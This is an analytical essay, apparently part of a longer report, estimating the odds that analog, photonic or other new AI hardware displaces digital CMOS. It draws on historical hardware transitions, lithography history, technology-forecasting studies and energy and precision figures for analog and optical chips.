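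Sood and Tellis also tested whether they could predict which technologies would unseat a market leader. They left out one technology at a time, fitted a statistical model to the others, and used it to forecast the missing one from what was known when it entered the market. The model identified 63% of the technologies that succeeded and correctly ruled out 71% of those that did not. With a base rate of 22%, a positive prediction would raise the probability to 38%, and a negative one would lower it to 13%. Even with details of price, performance and the firm's background, the model moved the odds by only about a factor of two.

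### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Experts might still do better than a statistical model, but their record is not encouraging. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a forecaster cannot assume that "nothing will replace CMOS" is more likely to be right just because it sounds cautious.

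*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, eight experts rated each prediction on a five-point scale, and Albright used the average. Fewer than half of the predictions proved good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication did.

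That success gives little support to forecasts of a new kind of chip. A prediction about what computers will be able to do can come true whatever hardware they use, and for decades improvements in silicon made such predictions come true. The more useful finding is that forecasts two well-known futurists had labelled "very likely" came true less than half the time. When a developer says its hardware is very likely to win, a forecaster should therefore assign a much lower probability.

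Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The first result gives some support to counting cases, and the second is a reason to trust a figure for 2030 more than one for 2040.

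### Whether fourteen cases are enough

A sceptic can object that a record this small proves very little. Depending on the prior, the same fourteen failures give the next challenger a 0.4%, 3.3% or 6.3% chance of success. Changing which challengers are on the list can put Laplace's estimate anywhere from 4.8% to 12.5%, even if no success is added. The decimal places are therefore meaningless, and someone who already believed in photonic computing could reasonably say that the record gave them little reason to change their mind.

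As the objection says, these cases can't reliably distinguish a 4% chance of displacement from an 8% chance, but they can still rule out much higher ones. If challengers typically had a 40% chance, fourteen independent failures would occur about once in 1,300 tries, and the chance of all six closed cases failing would be under 5%. With an effective sample of five, the chance that all would fail is 8%, which is weaker evidence against a 40% rate. Anyone who gives a new challenger a 40% chance therefore needs a specific reason why it differs from the earlier ones.

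Engineers have the same problem when they estimate the reliability of equipment that has never failed. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reports that using data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results than a prior meant to express ignorance. A forecaster could do the same here by treating the 22% from Sood and Tellis as earlier evidence of, say, two successes in nine cases. Adding the fourteen failures gives 2/23, or 8.7%, and adding only the six closed ones gives 2/15, or 13%. The choice of nine depends on how similar the forecaster thinks printers and light bulbs are to computer logic. A forecaster who thinks them less similar should use a smaller number, which lowers the estimate.

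## Cases in which new computing hardware did displace the old

The list of past challengers excludes winners by definition, so studying success requires a list of winners. Since the 1950s, new computing hardware has displaced old at least six times. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, semiconductor memory replaced magnetic cores, and CMOS replaced bipolar logic. Flash took over much of the work of disks, GPUs replaced central processing units (CPUs) for neural networks, and optical links replaced copper over growing distances.

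### Tubes and magnetic cores

ENIAC, a computer finished in 1946, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and used 200 kilowatts to perform 5,000 additions a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Complete History Of Mainframe Computing*. A tube releases electrons from a heated element, so it draws power constantly and eventually burns out. Transistors sold first in hearing aids and portable radios, where tubes drained the batteries. In 1959 IBM delivered the 7090, a transistor version of its tube-based 709. The 7090 was about six times as fast and could run the 709's programs. Mody stresses that the change was gradual, since tubes kept decisive advantages in some uses for many years.

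A core memory stores each bit in the magnetisation of a small ring with wires threaded through it. The main memory of IBM's System/360 Model 195, announced in 1969, took 756 nanoseconds per cycle. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1975 used memory chips that Etiemble lists at 48 nanoseconds, about a sixteenth as long. This comparison slightly overstates the chips' advantage, because a complete memory takes longer than any one chip in it. Computer makers first used semiconductor memory for small caches, because core was too slow for them. Its use beyond caches depended on price, and Intel's 1103, a 1-kilobit chip introduced in 1970, soon cost about a cent per bit, which was low enough to compete with core.

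### Bipolar logic to CMOS

The fastest bipolar computers usually used emitter-coupled logic, in which each gate steers a steady current down one of two paths. These gates are fast, but they use power even when they aren't switching. CMOS gates were slower but didn't draw a steady current, so makers of digital watches were among their early customers. Etiemble considers power the main reason that CMOS eventually replaced bipolar logic.

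The other reason was that CMOS fitted more transistors on a chip. In the 1980s a bipolar chip held perhaps 20,000 transistors and a CMOS chip up to 200,000, according to *Major Technology Misses of the 80's and 90's* (Sachs, 2008). Bipolar chips also had four times as many defects per unit area. A bipolar processor therefore needed many chips, and signals lost time travelling between them. A CMOS processor could fit on one chip, where short wires made up for slow gates. In 1988 the computer maker Intergraph had a bipolar processor that used 48 logic chips and 500 watts to run at 150 megahertz. It never went into production, because a CMOS alternative reached 100 megahertz with much less power and at a lower cost. By 1991 bipolar chips did not always have a faster clock either. The bipolar R6000 microprocessor ran at 60 megahertz, and the CMOS R4000, from the same designers, ran at 100.

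CMOS also improved on a regular schedule. Etiemble explains that each new generation cut a transistor's dimensions by about 30%, which halved its area and power and allowed a clock about 40% faster. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without giving off more heat.

Even so, IBM's mainframes took a long time to change to CMOS. IBM had helped to develop CMOS and then dropped it, and Mody writes that the rest of the industry forced the company to take it up again. The bipolar mainframes that IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi released in 1990 used water-cooled chips of 10,000 to 20,000 gates, each giving off 20 to 30 watts, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a mid-range IBM model costing $1.5 million with a $10,000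 personal computer built around a CMOS chip, Intel's 486. The mainframe was only about twice as fast, so it cost about 75 times as much per unit of speed, although the price also bought much better connections to disks and other equipment.

IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one in 1994, according to two of its engineers (Slegel and Averill, 1999). The new machines were good value but slow. Tech Monitor reported that sales of IBM's big water-cooled models rose in 1994. IBM advertised the CMOS machines to small and mid-size companies as well as large ones, and customers who needed more speed could link as many as 32 of them.

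Hitachi instead improved bipolar logic by mixing it with CMOS on the same chips. By 1998 its processors ran 150 million instructions per second (MIPS), according to the journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan, while IBM's CMOS processors had reached 45 and then 63. Speed mattered greatly to the largest customers. By Hitachi's own surveys, 4% of mainframe users accounted for 40% of the processing capacity consumed each year, and Hitachi had won about half of that business, compared with its usual market share of 5 to 10%. In 1996, someone looking only at the top of the market could reasonably have concluded that IBM's move to CMOS was a mistake.

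In 1997 IBM's fourth CMOS generation, the G4, passed 400 MIPS and overtook the largest bipolar machine IBM had ever made. IBM then announced the end of its bipolar development, according to Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997). The G5 followed in 1998 and matched Hitachi's 150 MIPS per processor. With ten processors it reached 1,040 MIPS, against about 975 for Hitachi's ten-processor machine, Tech Monitor reported. Prickett Morgan expected the G5 to cost about $6,000 per MIPS, while Hitachi charged $8,000. The Japanese museum says CMOS overtook bipolar in 1999. The dates differ mainly because the accounts compare different machines. After 2000 Hitachi bought its mainframe chips from IBM.

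The whole G5 processor, with 25 million transistors, gave off about 25 watts, roughly as much as one of the many logic chips in a 1990 mainframe. Its design was simpler than that of IBM's last bipolar processors, which could start several instructions at once. Customers did not have to replace their software, because the G5's instruction set was compatible with that of the 1964 System/360. IBM paid much of the cost of the change. The Four Hundred (1995), a newsletter about IBM's computers, reported that the company was spending heavily to rework its mainframe software for the CMOS machines.

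### Flash, GPUs and optical links

Flash memory has only partly displaced disks. It first sold in cameras, music players and phones, which needed small storage that could survive being dropped. Flash drives then took over in laptops, where they fitted the same sockets as disks. Around 2020, manufacturers began shipping more flash drives than disk drives, but the disks still held several times as much data in total and cost much less per byte.

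GPUs overtook CPUs for neural networks in about 2012. That year Google described a billion-connection network that it had trained on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. A year later a group at Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs. Video game sales had already paid for the development of GPUs, which worked alongside CPUs in the same computers. CPUs had stopped getting much faster because higher clock speeds would have overheated them.

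Optical fibre first replaced copper over the longest distances. The first optical cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000 telephone calls at once, about ten times as many as the copper cable before it. In the 1990s, according to IBM's history of the System/390, fibre let customers put equipment up to about five miles from their mainframe. Copper's losses grow with both distance and data rate, so every increase in data rate shortens the distance over which copper is the better choice. Fibre has therefore replaced copper at different times on links of different lengths, and copper has lasted longest on links of a metre or two.

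### What the winners had in common

Four conditions recur in these cases. Manufacturers could often make the new hardware in existing factories. It had a first market that the incumbent served badly. The incumbent was close to a physical limit, and customers could adopt the new part without replacing the rest of the system. The table scores each condition as 1 for yes, ½ for partly and 0 for no, both for these cases and for three failed challengers.

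| New hardware | Existing factories | Badly served first market | Incumbent near a limit | Fits the existing system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Displaced the incumbent* | | | | | |
| Transistors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Semiconductor memory | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 3½ |
| CMOS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Flash | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 3½ |
| GPUs | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3½ |
| Optical links | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
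| *Failed* | | | | | |
| IBM's Josephson logic | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Gallium arsenide logic | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Analog neural chips | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPUs lose half a point because programmers had to rewrite the most demanding parts of their software. Josephson logic gets half a point because the NSA badly wanted faster machines but was a very small market. Intel's analog neural chip is the most informative failure. Intel made it using an existing memory process, and it worked with an ordinary personal computer, but hardly anyone needed it.

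Having a first market is the condition that best separates the winners from the failures. All six winners had one, while the three failures scored half a point in total. With so few cases, a forecaster should smooth these shares with Laplace's rule, which gives (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 88%, for the winners and (½ + 1)/(3 + 2), or 30%, for the failures. After smoothing, the condition is about three times as common among winners as among failures.

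That figure is probably too high, because whoever fills in such a table already knows which technology won. Hindsight is most likely to distort the third column. In 1980 an IBM engineer would have said that silicon was close to its limit, since IBM's calculations showed that a fast silicon mainframe would overheat, so Josephson logic would have scored 1½ instead of ½. The other columns are easier to fill in accurately in advance, because anyone can check whether a factory or a paying customer exists.

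### How an old technology outlives its predicted limit

According to Sachs, companies kept trying bipolar and gallium arsenide processors partly because they feared that CMOS would stop shrinking. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and many engineers thought that its wavelength would soon limit how small transistors could be. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) traced that prediction and showed why it kept failing.

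The smallest feature a printing machine can resolve is *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ NA. NA is the numerical aperture, which grows with the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends mostly on the mask that carries the pattern and on the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In the late 1970s experts took *k*₁ to be 1, the largest practical NA to be 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength to be 0.24 micrometres. They therefore put the limit at 0.24 ÷ 0.167, or about 1.4 micrometres, and concluded that X-rays or electron beams would have to take over before 1990.

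The value of 0.167 came from chipmakers' working practice, though it looked like a physical limit. A larger lens resolves finer detail but keeps it in focus over a shorter depth, given by 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be at least three times the feature size. Setting 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA² equal to 3 × wavelength ÷ NA gives an NA of 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. When chipmakers learned to keep wafers flatter and better aligned, they could accept a depth about equal to the feature size, and the permitted NA rose to 0.5. Nikon and Canon learned to make the larger lenses. Better resists and process control also lowered *k*₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With an NA of 0.5 and the laboratory value of *k*₁, the same wavelength could print features of 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the supposed limit.

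The rivals had to solve their own problems while the feature size they needed to match kept shrinking. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres. By 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying, and IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on them. Henderson also reports that experts in 1994 expected optical printing to reach its limit at about 0.2 micrometres and lose its leading position within three or four years, but that forecast was wrong too.

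Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, examined all ten new generations of lithography equipment that reached the market between 1972 and 2009. When it went on sale, each generation offered finer resolution than the leading equipment, but only seven took the lead. For each generation, Adner and Kapoor considered whether the new machine needed new kinds of mask and resist, and how much the old machine could still improve.

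| | Old machine could improve little | Old machine could improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Existing masks and resists worked | Four contests, won in 2 to 5 years | One contest, won in 7 years |
| New masks or resists needed | Two contests, both lost | Three contests: two won in 11 years, one lost |

All five lithography machines that worked with existing masks and resists won, and only two of the other five did. This is better evidence that fitting into the existing system matters than the nine-row scoring table is, because Adner and Kapoor included every contest rather than starting from a list of winners. Their analysis still involves some hindsight, since they measured how much an old machine could improve by how much it later improved.

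They also found that the arrival of a rival can prolong an old technology. Canon put off building machines for a shorter wavelength and fitted bigger lenses to its old ones. Research on lenses for an even shorter wavelength, 157 nanometres, improved the 193-nanometre machines it was meant to replace. When the 193-nanometre generation ran late, the industry moved its research money back to the previous one. The industry's 1991 plan had put that older generation's limit at 250 nanometres, but by 2001 it was printing 130-nanometre features. Research on alternative AI hardware could help silicon in a similar way, for example if work on analog chips led to better low-precision arithmetic for digital ones.

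All seven winners were improved forms of optical printing. The two challengers that used X-rays or electron beams instead of ordinary optics both lost, and another two approaches, ion beams and electron projection, never left the laboratory. Improvements to optical printing therefore won seven times out of eight, while none of the four attempts to replace it succeeded. Extreme ultraviolet machines, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is close to that of X-rays, did reach volume production in about 2019, some thirty years after the date experts first gave for the end of conventional optical printing.

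### How the successes change the base rate

Adding the six displacements to the fourteen challengers would not give a valid base rate, because the six were selected for having succeeded. The combined list would have six successes in twenty cases, which would raise the next challenger's chance under Laplace's rule from 6.3% to 32%. A fair count would also have to include every similar failure, such as magnetic bubble memory, which tried to replace existing memory and storage. The six cases can still help to show which conditions accompany success.

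Most of the six also fail the test for a challenger, because semiconductor memory, flash and optical links do no arithmetic, and GPUs are themselves digital CMOS. If the forecast includes GPUs at all, it should count them in favor of digital CMOS, as an example of the incumbent adapting to a new kind of work.

The remaining cases are transistors and CMOS. Transistors replaced tubes as the device that does the arithmetic, which is what today's challengers propose to do to CMOS. Including CMOS is more debatable, but its transistors work differently from those in the bipolar logic it replaced, and the circuits have little in common. A sceptic could still class the change with the lithography generations that kept the old principle, because both technologies use silicon transistors. However, leaving CMOS out would bias the count, because it was the winner among several candidates to succeed bipolar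 logic in the 1980s, including Josephson and gallium arsenide circuits.

| Cases counted | Cases | Displacements | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 challengers | 14 | 0 | 6.3% |
| With CMOS | 15 | 1 | 11.8% |
| With CMOS and transistors | 16 | 2 | 16.7% |
| With CMOS, transistors and five forgotten logic projects | 21 | 2 | 13.0% |
| Closed cases only, with CMOS and transistors | 8 | 2 | 30.0% |
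| With all six displacements | 20 | 6 | 31.8% |

The fourth row is the fairest. A class that starts early enough to include the transistor should also include its contemporaries, and the five forgotten projects (among them logic built from magnetic cores) add some of them. The row still leaves out some early failures, so 13% is more likely to be too high than too low. The figure for closed cases is skewed further upward because it also excludes the eight censored challengers.

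Counting by time changes the estimate more. The main logic device has changed twice in the eighty years since ENIAC, in about 1960 and about 1990. With two changes in *T* years, the rule that gave 14% for the next decade now gives a probability of 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))³ for another change in the next *t* years, or 30% for *T* = 80 and *t* = 10. This assumes that a change is as likely now as in the 1950s, when the incumbent had far fewer factories and much less software behind it. The thirty-six years since the last change are weak evidence that changes have become less likely.

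A forecaster can adjust the 13% for how well a challenger meets the four conditions. The threefold ratio for a first market is too high because of hindsight, and multiplying separate ratios for all four conditions would count much of the same evidence more than once. A single factor of two in either direction is more cautious, and it matches what Sood and Tellis's statistical model achieved in other markets. The 13% is equivalent to odds of 3 to 20, which become 6 to 20 (23%) for a challenger that meets most of the conditions and 3 to 40 (7%) for one that meets few of them.

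## Arguments that AI workloads and slower silicon break the pattern

A base rate from past challengers is a poor guide if conditions have since changed, and supporters of new AI hardware give four reasons to think they have. Neural networks rely mostly on one operation and tolerate imprecise arithmetic, silicon improves more slowly than it did in the 1980s, and data centres are running short of electric power.

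The table gives a judgement of how much each argument should change a challenger's odds. A factor of 2 doubles the odds, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

| Argument | Niche product or component (levels 1 and 2) | Displacement (levels 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks mostly multiply matrices | 2 | 1.3 |
| Neural networks tolerate low precision | 1.3 | 1 |
| Silicon improves more slowly | 1.3 | 1.5 |
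| Electric power limits data centres | 1.2 | 1.2 |

### Matrix multiplication and the cost of conversion

Optical logic failed for lack of a good general-purpose gate. A challenger built for neural networks does not need one, because it can do matrix multiplication well and leave the rest to ordinary chips. This argument holds only if multiplication accounts for much of the total resources used, and the challenger still uses fewer resources when the conversion of numbers between digital and analog form is included.

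The argument that conversion can take little energy per multiplication relies on large arrays. An analog or optical array with *N* inputs and *N* outputs performs *N*² multiplications for about 2*N* conversions. If converting one input and one output takes energy *c*, the conversion energy per multiplication is *c*/*N*. The array beats a digital chip when *c*/*N* is less than the energy of one digital multiplication, provided that the array itself uses almost no energy. An Nvidia H100 uses about 0.25 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication, so the array breaks even at *N* = *c*/0.25, with *c* in picojoules.

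Published values of *c* differ about a hundredfold. *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026) assumes 1 picojoule for each conversion, so *c* is 2 picojoules and the break-even size is 8. For an 8-bit optical network, *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) assumes 2 picojoules for each input conversion and 4 for each output conversion, which gives a break-even size of 24. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) assumes 100 picojoules for each input and each output, including the laser light and its modulation, which gives a break-even size of 800.

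The higher figure looks more realistic for optics. McMahon mentions commercial optical transceivers that carry 400 gigabits a second on about 10 watts. That is 25 picojoules a bit, or 200 for an 8-bit number, although these devices are built to send data over long distances. He thinks an optical processor will probably need *N* above 10,000 before it gains in energy or throughput. The lowest estimates also tend to be incomplete. The one based on 1 picojoule excludes the digital processor that runs the calculation and its memory traffic.

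Most arrays are much smaller than 10,000 by 10,000, and joining small arrays together does not increase the number of multiplications per conversion. A larger model therefore gains nothing on this measure once its matrices exceed the size of the array. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates 512-by-512 arrays. A layer with a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would need 64 of them, each converting its own 512 inputs and 512 outputs. That makes 65,536 conversions for 16.8 million multiplications, or 256 multiplications per conversion, compared with 2,048 for a single array large enough to hold the whole matrix.

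Converting signals between analog and digital form can still be the largest use of energy when the multiplication uses almost none. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) models an image-recognition network on a photonic chip and finds that analog-to-digital converters use more energy than any other part. It still estimates a more than tenfold advantage over an Nvidia A100, but the A100 dates from 2020 and the photonic figures come from a model of the chip.

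The design McMahon considers most promising in the near term sends light through open space instead of along a chip. It would multiply a vector of about 10,000 numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix every nanosecond. That is 10¹⁷ multiplications a second, equal to 25 H100s by his figures. With *c* at 200 picojoules, conversion would take 2 kilowatts, while digital chips would need up to 25 kilowatts for the same multiplications. The scaling argument is therefore sound in principle, but the machine would need 100 million adjustable elements, about ten times as many as the commercial light modulators he describes have, and 10,000 inputs and outputs that all run at a gigahertz.

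### What remains after multiplication becomes free

More efficient multiplication can save at most the energy that multiplication uses. By Amdahl's law, if an operation takes a fraction *f* of a system's energy and is made *s* times more efficient, the whole system becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as efficient. If multiplication takes 30% of the energy, eliminating that use entirely makes the system 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as efficient. A tenfold gain would require multiplication to take at least 90% of the energy.

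Multiplication plausibly accounts for 30% of the energy used in a busy data centre. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy used to run language models, with the rest going to processors, memory, fans and other equipment. If the GPU share is 60% and half of that goes on multiplication, multiplication uses 30% of the total. Even if a challenger eliminated all of the GPUs' energy use, total energy use would fall by a factor of 2.5.

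The share of a GPU's energy that goes to arithmetic depends on how many users it serves at once. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an A100 uses 105 picojoules to read a byte from main memory and 0.7 picojoules to perform one 16-bit matrix operation. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes 210 picojoules, while using it for one multiplication and one addition takes 1.4. With one user, fetching the weights takes 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. When the chip processes requests in a batch, it reads each weight once for all of them, so fetching and arithmetic use equal energy at about 150 simultaneous requests.

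The energy needed to read a model's weights from memory weakens the case for photonic processors that still get their weights from ordinary memory, and strengthens the case for analog in-memory computing, which keeps the weights in place. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that a device that fetches all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from low-power memory uses 2.24 joules for each token, the word or part of a word that a model generates at each step. An in-memory chip would avoid that energy use. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that such chips would have 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit on the chip.

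Few useful models fit on an analog chip. McMahon cites an IBM array with about 10 million memory cells per square centimetre, and IBM's analog language chip, described below, used four cells for each weight. A 14-billion-parameter model built that way would need 56 billion cells, which at the array's density would take up 5,600 square centimetres of silicon, or about eight wafers. A single GPU can hold the same model in its memory. Stacked memory would help a great deal, and *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it could make some large models up to a thousand times as energy-efficient as on GPUs. Nobody has shown this on a working chip of that size.

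Faster multiplication can also save energy indirectly. In simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, doubling a GPU's multiplication speed alone saved at most 6% of the energy. When they also re-optimised how the model ran, the saving for generating text reached 31%, because the faster chip could serve larger batches without keeping users waiting. A simple Amdahl calculation leaves out this indirect saving. But a faster digital chip, like the one they simulated, would bring the same benefit.

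Other operations would still need digital circuits. The most important is attention, in which a language model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention is also a matrix multiplication, but the model produces both matrices as it runs. Analog memory suits weights that stay the same for months, so most designs, including the one Karfakis and Gupta simulate, compute attention digitally.

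Attention's share of the multiplications grows with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights and uses each one once per token. Attention adds about 2*dn* multiplications per token, where *n* is the number of tokens so far. The two are equal when *n* is 6*d*, or about 25,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. At 100,000 tokens, a length that AI agents often reach, only 20% of the multiplications use fixed weights. Eliminating those would cut the total arithmetic by a factor of 1.25.

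Researchers are trying to run attention on analog hardware too. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) simulates storing the attention data in analog memory, using errors measured on hundreds of chips, and protects about 5% of the entries from noise. Developers of digital models are also reducing the computation attention needs by applying it to only part of the earlier text for each token, which would raise the share of fixed-weight multiplications again.

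Changes in model design are a risk for any specialised chip, because model designers can change their designs faster than chip designers can. The risk is greatest for hardware with permanent weights. *Physical Foundation Models* proposes storing a whole network in a block of glass, with a model a thousand times as large needing only ten times as much energy per use. But every new version of the model would require a new block.

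The matrix multiplication argument still deserves some weight. Intel's 1989 analog neural chip also did little except multiply and add, and it failed mainly because few people needed that. There is now a very large market for those operations, which makes a niche or a role inside a digital system about twice as likely, since either needs only one task that suits the hardware. McMahon expects optical processors to succeed first where the input is already light, as in a camera. Displacement requires good performance on whole models as they change, so it is enough to raise the likelihood of levels 3 and 4 by a factor of 1.3.

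### How much precision language models need

Digital circuits became dominant partly because errors accumulate in analog ones. Supporters of analog hardware reply that neural networks do not need exact answers. According to McMahon, any analog computer has difficulty exceeding 10 bits of effective precision, but a trained network often works well with fewer than 8.

Most of the recent evidence on language models comes from simulations of analog chips. The table shows average scores on several tests, and the tests differ between studies.

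| Study | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Ordinary score | Analog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ALBERT, 7.1 million | Real chip | – | 1.8% lower |
| Büchel and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, about 1 billion | Simulated | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | Simulated | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion | Simulated | 74.4% | 72.2% |

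The real chip, described in Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025), *Demonstration of Transformer-Based ALBERT Model on a 14nm Analog AI Inference Chip*, held the model in 28.3 million phase-change memory cells. Each cell stores a number as the electrical conductance of a material, which is set by heating. The conductances drifted, which lowered accuracy by roughly 5% within 30 days, and recalibration cut the loss to less than 1%. *An Analog-AI Chip for Energy-Efficient Speech Recognition and Transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier IBM system that ran a speech model with 45 million weights. The largest model in the table is about 300 times that size, and the leading commercial models are much larger still.

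Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, applied noise measured on a 64-core chip to two models. Phi-3-mini lost an average of 8 points on accuracy tests. They then retrained it on 20 billion tokens of its own output while adding random errors to the weights and limiting their range. Retraining cut the loss to 3.8 points but took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours. Noise also affected behaviour that accuracy tests do not cover. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests without noise and 73% with it. The retrained model refused 81% with noise.

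Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining. In an analog array, one unusually large number can force the whole array to use a wide range, which leaves little precision for the smaller numbers. Their method subtracts the average input beforehand and mixes the columns to spread out large values, and digital circuits undo these changes afterwards. This adds less than 1% to the number of operations. In a simulation with 6-bit converters, Phi-4 scored 72.2% with the method and 27% without it, about what guessing would achieve on the mostly multiple-choice questions. Larger models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones, which is encouraging for analog hardware. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones to compensate for noise.

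Multiple-choice tests may understate the effect of noise. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out that a language model generates each token partly from its own earlier output, so one wrong token caused by noise can lead to errors in everything that follows. If noise caused a harmful error once every 10,000 tokens on average, a 10,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The retrained Phi-3-mini lost 8.6 points on mathematics problems requiring step-by-step solutions, more than twice its average loss. *Beyond Autoregression* proposes switching to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly and can revise earlier words. That might work, but the hardware's success would then depend on developers adopting a different kind of model.

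The more serious difficulty is that digital chips benefit from low precision too. Büchel and colleagues also tested digital versions of Phi-3-mini with 4-bit weights. The best scored 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for the analog version. A digital version restricted to fixed input ranges, as the analog hardware was, scored 65.7%. At similar accuracy, the analog chip has to compete with a 4-bit digital chip, which costs much less to run than a 16-bit one. Extra precision also slows analog hardware. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* reports that IBM's 64-core chip has an effective precision of 3 to 4 bits. Its high-precision mode runs at about a quarter of its top speed.

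Training is harder than running a finished model because it depends on adding up many tiny changes to the weights. Büchel and colleagues call analog in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training". This limitation reduces the available market but need not prevent displacement, since running models could account for well over 10% of AI computation.

Analog hardware is usable for AI because AI workloads tolerate low precision, and without that tolerance even a niche would be unlikely. The results justify a modest factor of 1.3 for levels 1 and 2. The factor for displacement is 1, because the same tolerance has made digital CMOS cheaper.

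### Whether silicon has slowed down

In the 1980s, silicon could improve fast enough to erase a challenger's lead before the challenger reached the market. Ganesh (2020), in *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design*, says that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, protected CMOS from novel devices. McMahon makes a similar case for optics, arguing that heat and energy use now hold electronics back. Photonic components have improved greatly since the 1980s because of spending on cameras and communications.

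The energy efficiency of transistors is clearly improving more slowly than it once did. Under the older scaling that Etiemble describes, each generation cut the energy per operation to 36% of its previous value (0.5 ÷ 1.4), a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, advertises that its 5-nanometre process uses 30% less power than its 7-nanometre process at the same speed, a gain of only 1.4 times. It advertises a 25 to 30% power saving over the previous generation for its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025.

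Measurements of finished chips also show slow gains in energy efficiency. For 16-bit matrix operations, Karfakis and colleagues use 0.70 picojoules for the A100, which TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 for the H100, which came two years later on a 5-nanometre-class process. Both figures come from the same set of measurements. The gain is 1.35 times, about what the better transistors alone would provide. Memory improved even less, from 13.1 picojoules per bit to 11.7. This helps the case for analog in-memory computing, because the memory energy it tries to avoid is falling slowly.

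Improvement in AI chips as a whole has slowed much less. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that their energy efficiency improved by about 40% a year and the cost of computation fell by about 30% a year. The older transistor scaling was not much faster, with a gain of about 49% a year at one generation every 2.6 years.

Number formats explain much of the difference. Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough separation of their effect from that of other improvements. The table shows each chip's nominal speed divided by its maximum power.

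| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations per joule | 4-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 2.9 trillion | – |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4.2 trillion | 8.3 trillion |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 3.6 trillion | 10.7 trillion |

Operations per joule rose by a factor of 3.75 in three years, or 55% a year, from the H100 at 8 bits to Blackwell Ultra at 4 bits. The switch from 8 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 3, and everything else, including transistors and design, for only 1.25. In 2025 the 8-bit figure fell because Nvidia devoted more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. These are peak figures, and real programs run more slowly. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has a nominal 4-bit training speed 2.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra, but it draws more power, so the gain per joule is smaller.

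Designers cannot keep shortening numbers, because two more halvings would take the numbers from 4 bits to 1, and models may not tolerate that. If progress then depended on transistors alone, at 1.4 times every three years, it would slow to about 13% a year. Digital chips that improve 40% a year erase a challenger's tenfold lead in about 7 years, which is less time than a new kind of hardware usually needs to reach volume production. At 13% a year, they would need 19 years to erase the same lead.

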